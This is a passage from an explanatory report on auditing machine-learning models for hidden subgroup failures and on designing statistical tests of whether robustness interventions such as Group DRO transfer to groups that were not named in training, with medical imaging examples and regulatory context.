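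To *certify* groups, they calculate a limit on the disparity of each group in a chosen family. In large samples, all of these limits hold at once with a stated probability, such as 95%, so an auditor can look at the results before choosing which groups to ask about. The method resamples the held-out data many times to see how far the estimates can stray by chance. It also works for infinite families with finite VC dimension, such as all ranges of age and income.

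Guarantees are weaker for smaller groups. In one simulation, prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The audit checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input at once. With 95% confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2 and at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1.

To *flag* groups that do badly, Cherian and Candès use a looser standard, because a false alarm is usually less harmful than a false assurance. They limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The procedure starts with a p-value for each of m groups, which is the probability of a result at least that bad if the group has no real problem. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

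k-th smallest p-value ≤ k · α / m

and flags the first k groups. In the example with 1,000 slices, a limit of α = 10% would raise the threshold from 18 errors to about 21. On average this flags eight or nine of the weak slices and about one ordinary slice.

Cherian and Candès applied this method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier criticism had focused on its higher false-positive rate for Black defendants. They audited combinations of race, sex and age for 6,781 people, looking for groups with a false-positive rate at least five percentage points above average. The audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, so the problem also affected young defendants of other races.

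The flagging method requires a list of groups that does not depend on the data used for the test. If there are too many possible groups to list, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the held-out data, using one part to find candidate groups and the other to test them. Neither method can examine a trait that the data don't record, and multicalibration's audits can't either.

### Subsets hidden by an average

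The tools above look for the weaknesses of a single model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for images on which better models do worse. Across many models, higher accuracy on data like the training set usually goes with higher accuracy on data from a new source. Researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. But an average can rise while accuracy falls on half of the images, as in this invented example:

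| Model | Familiar data | New data, subset A (half) | New data, subset B (half) | All new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 68% | 65% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then chooses a subset of a given size for which the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible. They chose the subset with one set of models and measured the correlation with others, so the result doesn't depend on the particular models used to choose it. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

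| Dataset | New data | Largest subset | Share of the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Other identities | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides | Another hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour slides | A further hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (objects) | Another photo collection | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | Another camera location | 1,500 | 25% |
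| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images but −0.60 in the subset OODSelect chose. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was weakly positive in subsets of the most frequently misclassified images, so OODSelect was not just selecting hard or mislabelled cases. In Terra Incognita, it tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, and to leave out bobcats centred in daylight photographs.

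The results are strong evidence that an average can hide losses, but they don't show how large the losses are. A correlation of −0.60 could occur with a drop of one point or 20. The subsets can also be hard to describe. Salaudeen and colleagues connect the X-ray subset with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But their "pleural other" label applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the new images, so a hospital couldn't identify the patients at risk from that label alone.

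These are not transfer effects either, because the models differ in architecture, pretraining and settings, not in whether they received a correction for a named group. But such a correction could likewise raise the average at a new hospital while making results worse for most of its patients.

### From finding a shortcut to correcting it

After a search finds a group, the developer still has to correct the model. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested both stages together in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small image datasets with a very strong shortcut in both the training and validation data, so there were few images without the shortcut for training or for choosing settings, as there might be in a hospital.

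Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find the groups. SpRAy makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that most influenced the model's decision, then clusters the heatmaps. Images of horses might form one cluster where the model relied on the animal and another where it relied on a copyright mark. A person can then label whole clusters instead of single images. Delzer and Bender ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

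SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, which limited the methods that depended on its labels, including Group DRO and DFR. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which does not need group labels. It makes small changes to an image until the model's decision flips, then adds the altered images to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful. Because few images lacked the shortcut, developers also could not reliably choose between models or settings, whichever correction method they used.

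### Searching before and after an intervention

A search can help measure transfer if the developer runs it on two matched models, one with the intervention and one without. If the search finds a slice outside the named groups, the developer can estimate the transfer effect by comparing the two models on fresh examples from that slice.

Searching only the original model would make the intervention look too good. In the example with 1,000 slices, the ordinary slices flagged by chance had an error rate of almost 19% in the first sample. If the developer reused that score for the old model and tested the new model on fresh images, an intervention that changed nothing would appear to cut the error rate to 10%. Searching only the new model creates the opposite bias. The developer should therefore search both models, combine the slices, and score both models on the same fresh examples.

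A developer could search more directly for groups that the intervention harmed. Spotlight needs only an embedding and a loss for each example, so the loss could be replaced with the *increase* in loss after the intervention. On UrbanCars, this search should find the cars that Group DRO harmed. The embedding should come from a separate model, because the intervention may change the audited model's features. The certification method of Cherian and Candès could use the difference between the two models' correctness, which would give a lower bound on the transfer effect for every group in the family simultaneously. The slice discovery studies described here did not make these comparisons, since they audited models one at a time.

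A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have one hidden weakness or none. Suppose also that the tool finds an existing weakness 48% of the time, as PlaneSpot did on photographs, and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls only from 50% to 34%.

More computing power might not solve this. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) notes that finding a disadvantaged subgroup is, in general, as hard as agnostic learning, which also makes multicalibration difficult for rich families of groups. The embedding may also fail to separate the group. As d'Eon and colleagues point out, a model that has learned the Waterbirds shortcut may represent mostly the background, so a search of its features could miss differences between kinds of bird. A rare group may have too few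 held-out examples to be distinguishable from chance, and a group with none, such as the patients of a later pandemic, cannot appear in the results.

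## What a convincing test of transfer requires

A test of transfer compares a model with the intervention to one without it, on groups that were not named in the intervention. A careful design can make the intervention the only plausible reason for a difference between the models. It is harder to know how far the result applies beyond the tested groups, because researchers cannot randomly sample groups they have not thought of.

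### Matched models and two controls

The two models should have the same training data, architecture, pretrained weights and amount of tuning. In their comparison of 20 algorithms, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each, chose the best on validation data, and reran it with three random seeds. An algorithm allowed more attempts than the others would have had more chances of a lucky result.

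Three runs per method are often too few. If both methods vary between runs as much as Group DRO did in Idrissi and colleagues' Waterbirds tests (a standard deviation of 3.4 points), the difference between two three-run averages has a 95% interval of about ±7.7 points. Ten runs per method would narrow the interval to about ±3.2 points.

Two more models help to explain any gain:

| Model | Reason to include it |
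|---|---|
| Standard training | Baseline for the transfer effect |
| Class rebalancing | Measures the effect of giving each label equal weight |
| The same method, with classes as its groups | Measures the effect of the method without any named attribute |
| The same method, with the named groups | Measures the full intervention |

The benefit of naming the groups is the difference between the last two rows, and it can be much smaller than the transfer effect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Group DRO with classes as its groups raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert by 33 points, from 41.7% to 74.7%. The 28-point gain from Group DRO with race or gender labels is therefore not evidence that those labels helped.

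### Choosing and hiding the withheld groups

The labels of a withheld group should not be used to train or tune the method or to decide when to stop training, since using them for tuning alone can account for much of a method's gain. They also should not influence the method's design, though this is harder to ensure. Waterbirds has been a standard benchmark since 2019, so people designing new methods know they will be tested on misleading backgrounds. They may keep only the ideas that work on Waterbirds, even if the final method uses no background labels. The surest remedy is for somebody else to choose the withheld groups and keep them secret until the method is final.

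A study should also state where each method used group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* uses separate marks in its tables for labels used in training, refitting and tuning. It also notes that one method, GSR, used group-labelled validation examples in a comparison where the other methods had none.

The test should withhold some groups that share a cause of error with the named groups and some that do not, because the result can depend on which kind is tested. Group DRO that targeted the link between sex and hair colour probably improved accuracy on blond men with glasses, but Group DRO that targeted backgrounds lowered accuracy on cars with an unusual object. The test should also include groups that the standard model already classifies well, because they have the most accuracy to lose.

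Researchers can measure how closely two attributes are related. Yang and colleagues use *normalised mutual information* to measure how closely an attribute A tracks the label Y:

2 · I(A; Y) / ( H(A) + H(Y) )

H is the uncertainty about a variable, and I is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It could also be used to compare a named attribute with a withheld one, but only within each class. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are associated with the same type of car in 90.5% of the training images. If the two types are equally common, the score is 0.55, but only because both shortcuts are correlated with the label. Within either class, the score is 0.

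Before seeing any results, researchers should write down which groups they will withhold, how they will measure performance, and the smallest loss that counts as harm. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for testing medical models on subgroups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results.

### Results for every group

A study should report both models' results on every withheld group, because a worst-group score or a gap can hide a drop in performance, as the UrbanCars results showed. When one label is rare, the study should report more than accuracy. In the invented group below, 10% of patients are ill, and the intervention makes the model predict illness more often.

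| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (ill patients detected) | 50% | 75% |
| Specificity (healthy patients cleared) | 95% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 82.2% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 72.5% | 79% |
| AUC, if the scores follow bell curves | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The transfer effect is −8.3 points in accuracy but +6.5 points in balanced accuracy. The AUC shows that the model ranks patients no better or worse than before. A developer could have produced the same change by lowering the old model's decision threshold.

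Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern when they compared racial groups on chest X-rays. Specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between the groups, but AUC did not. The same threshold produced a different mix of errors in each group, even though the model ranked patients about equally well in all of them.

### How many examples each group needs

For a model with accuracy p on n test examples, the 95% interval is approximately

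p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 200 examples and 80% accuracy, that is ±5.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples.

| Examples in the group | 95% interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points |

The formula fails for very small groups. If a model correctly classifies all ten examples in a group, the formula gives an interval of 100% ± 0. Sutariya and Petersen instead use the *Wilson interval*, which in this case runs from 72% to 100%.

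Performance on small groups can also be estimated using information from the rest of the data. *Model-based metrics* (2021) does this with a statistical model, and its estimates improved most for the smallest groups. However, a study of transfer should use this approach cautiously, because an estimate that relies partly on other groups could hide a loss that affects only one.

The interval on the transfer effect is wider. If researchers tested each model on a separate sample of 200 examples, both at 80% accuracy, it would be ±7.8 points. Testing both models on the same examples narrows it, because examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let b be the share of examples that only the new model gets right, and c the share that only the old model gets right. The transfer effect is b − c, with a 95% interval of approximately

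(b − c) ± 1.96 · √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

The intervals below are for 200 examples and two models with equal accuracy.

| Examples that only one model gets right | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|
| 32% (as expected if the errors are unrelated) | ±7.8 points |
| 20% | ±6.2 points |
| 10% | ±4.4 points |
| 4% | ±2.8 points |

Matched models often make many of the same mistakes, so comparing them on the same examples can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but 200 are rarely enough to rule out a small loss. If the models disagree on 10% of examples, an interval of ±2 points takes about 960 examples. At that rate, a study with about 2,000 would have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than two points when there is no true difference. These intervals account only for the choice of test examples, and variation between training runs would widen them.

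A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a group is unharmed, especially when a study tests many groups. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each group as the number of groups grows. This helps avoid false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. To claim that no group suffered, a study should show that every group's interval lies above the loss the researchers chose in advance, such as −2 points.

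### How many groups the test needs

Suppose the intervention harms none of ten withheld groups, drawn at random from a larger population of groups. If it harms a share q of that population, the probability of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰. That probability falls to 5% when q is about 26%, so the study can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the intervention harms a quarter of all groups.

| Withheld groups, none harmed | Highest plausible share harmed |
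|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one of the ten groups is harmed, the limit rises from 26% to 39%. The limit also rises if the tests can miss real harm. If each group's test would detect harm only 80% of the time, finding no harm in any of the ten groups gives a limit of 32%.

The calculation counts independent draws, but many benchmark groups are not independent. In UrbanCars, withholding one attribute, such as the object, produces several groups, and the results for all of them depend on how the model treats that object. A study that withholds two attributes therefore has closer to two independent draws than eight, no matter how many combinations it scores.

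An average can also give too favourable a picture. Suppose the average transfer effect over ten withheld groups is +3 points, with a between-group standard deviation of six points. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from −1 to +7 points. If effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for one new group from the same population runs from −11 to +17 points. A developer worried about a particular unknown group needs the wider interval.

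*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction for benchmark questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

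The weakest part of these calculations is the assumption of a random draw. Benchmarks contain the groups that somebody thought to label, which tend to have a name, a visible sign or a history of complaints, and are large enough to test. An unanticipated group may have none of these properties. The direction of the resulting error is unknown. Well-known shortcuts may be unusually strong, which would exaggerate the harm from leaving one out. But withheld identities may resemble the named ones more closely than an unexpected group would, which would exaggerate the benefit that transfers.

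Researchers can ensure that the withheld subgroups represent a limited population of subgroups by choosing them at random. For example, they could list every diagnosis code in a hospital's records that has at least 1,000 patients, draw 60 codes at random and withhold those groups. If the intervention harmed none of them, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that it harms at most about 5% of the groups on the list. They could not extend that conclusion to groups that aren't on the list, such as those defined by a scanner fault or an unrecorded habit.

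### What each claim needs

Studies of transfer can support claims of very different strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No harm to the listed withheld groups | Matched models, and an interval above the chosen loss for every group |
| Benefit to the listed withheld groups | The same, with every interval above zero |
| Benefit because of the named groups | A larger gain than from class rebalancing or from the same method with classes as groups |
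| Benefit to groups related to the named ones | Many withheld attributes with the same kind of relation, on several datasets |
| Benefit to most groups in a defined population | Dozens of groups drawn at random from that population |
| Benefit to groups in general | Repeated gains on groups that people identified only after the models were final, from many sources |

Even the last claim can only be about most groups, or the average group, of the kinds people later turn out to care about. It can't be about every group, because any new mistake harms some group. Evidence can make the claim more credible but can't prove it.

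One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. UrbanCars disproves the claim that training on named groups never harms other meaningful groups, which no number of favourable benchmarks could prove.

### Groups identified after the models are final

The test closest to the real question uses groups that nobody had in mind during development. It could work as follows:

1. The developer trains the matched models, then stores them and makes no further changes.
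2. Other people identify new groups from later events, such as a new scanner, a newly recognised disease subtype or a series of complaints.
3. They collect fresh examples of each group and score all the stored models on them.

The developer must keep the standard model even if only the corrected model is used. Relying on complaints about the corrected model to find groups would bias the comparison, just as searching only one model does. The groups should therefore also come from sources that don't depend on either model's errors.

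This design can take years, and the models may be out of date by the time enough groups appear. A quicker version would train the models on old data and test them on groups that doctors recognised later. However, the researchers would know about those groups when they designed the study, so somebody else would have to build the models.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues carried out part of such a test in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, then used a version of Domino to divide the images into 15 clusters. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age and race. One of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers then trained a new model with Group DRO, using membership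 of that cluster as the group label, and tested it on patients with pacemakers. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

The result is encouraging because neither training nor tuning used pacemaker labels, but it is weak evidence of transfer. The pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of them, the confidence interval for the difference between them would be about ±4.4 points even for ordinary accuracy, so chance could explain the gain. The researchers also used the pacemaker labels to describe the cluster before they chose it for training, so pacemakers influenced the design.

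The experiment also lacked a class-rebalanced comparison. At its usual threshold, the original model detected 47% of enlarged hearts and cleared 94% of the other patients, a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Its AUC of 0.86 implies that a lower threshold could have raised balanced accuracy to about 78% if the scores follow bell curves. Group DRO may therefore have helped patients with pacemakers simply by predicting an enlarged heart more often.

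### What official guidance asks for

The closest official guidance concerns medical devices. In January 2025, the FDA, which regulates them in the United States, published draft guidance on devices that use AI. It recommends several parts of the protocol:

- results by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and also by site and equipment;
- confidence intervals for all performance estimates;
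- subgroup results at each decision threshold that the device can use;
- test data that the developers can't access, generally from different sites than the development data.

The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also warns that users may not be able to see how a device performs on different disease subtypes, a problem known as hidden stratification.

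These recommendations concern one device's performance on listed characteristics. A developer could follow them all without training a matched standard model or withholding a group, and so without measuring a transfer effect. The recommendations are also not final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

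Current practice often lacks even ordinary subgroup reporting. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 19% had reporting on age subgroups and fewer than 4% had information on race or ethnicity. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires surveillance of high-risk medical AI after it reaches the market. This surveillance could identify new groups for a transfer test if the developer has kept a matched model for comparison.

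In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out plans for a voluntary US programme that would test AI models on blind data in a sealed environment, to prevent test data from leaking into training. A convincing test of transfer needs this kind of arrangement, which could also keep the identity of withheld groups secret from the people who design robustness methods. To measure transfer, developers would have to submit both the corrected model and its matched standard version.
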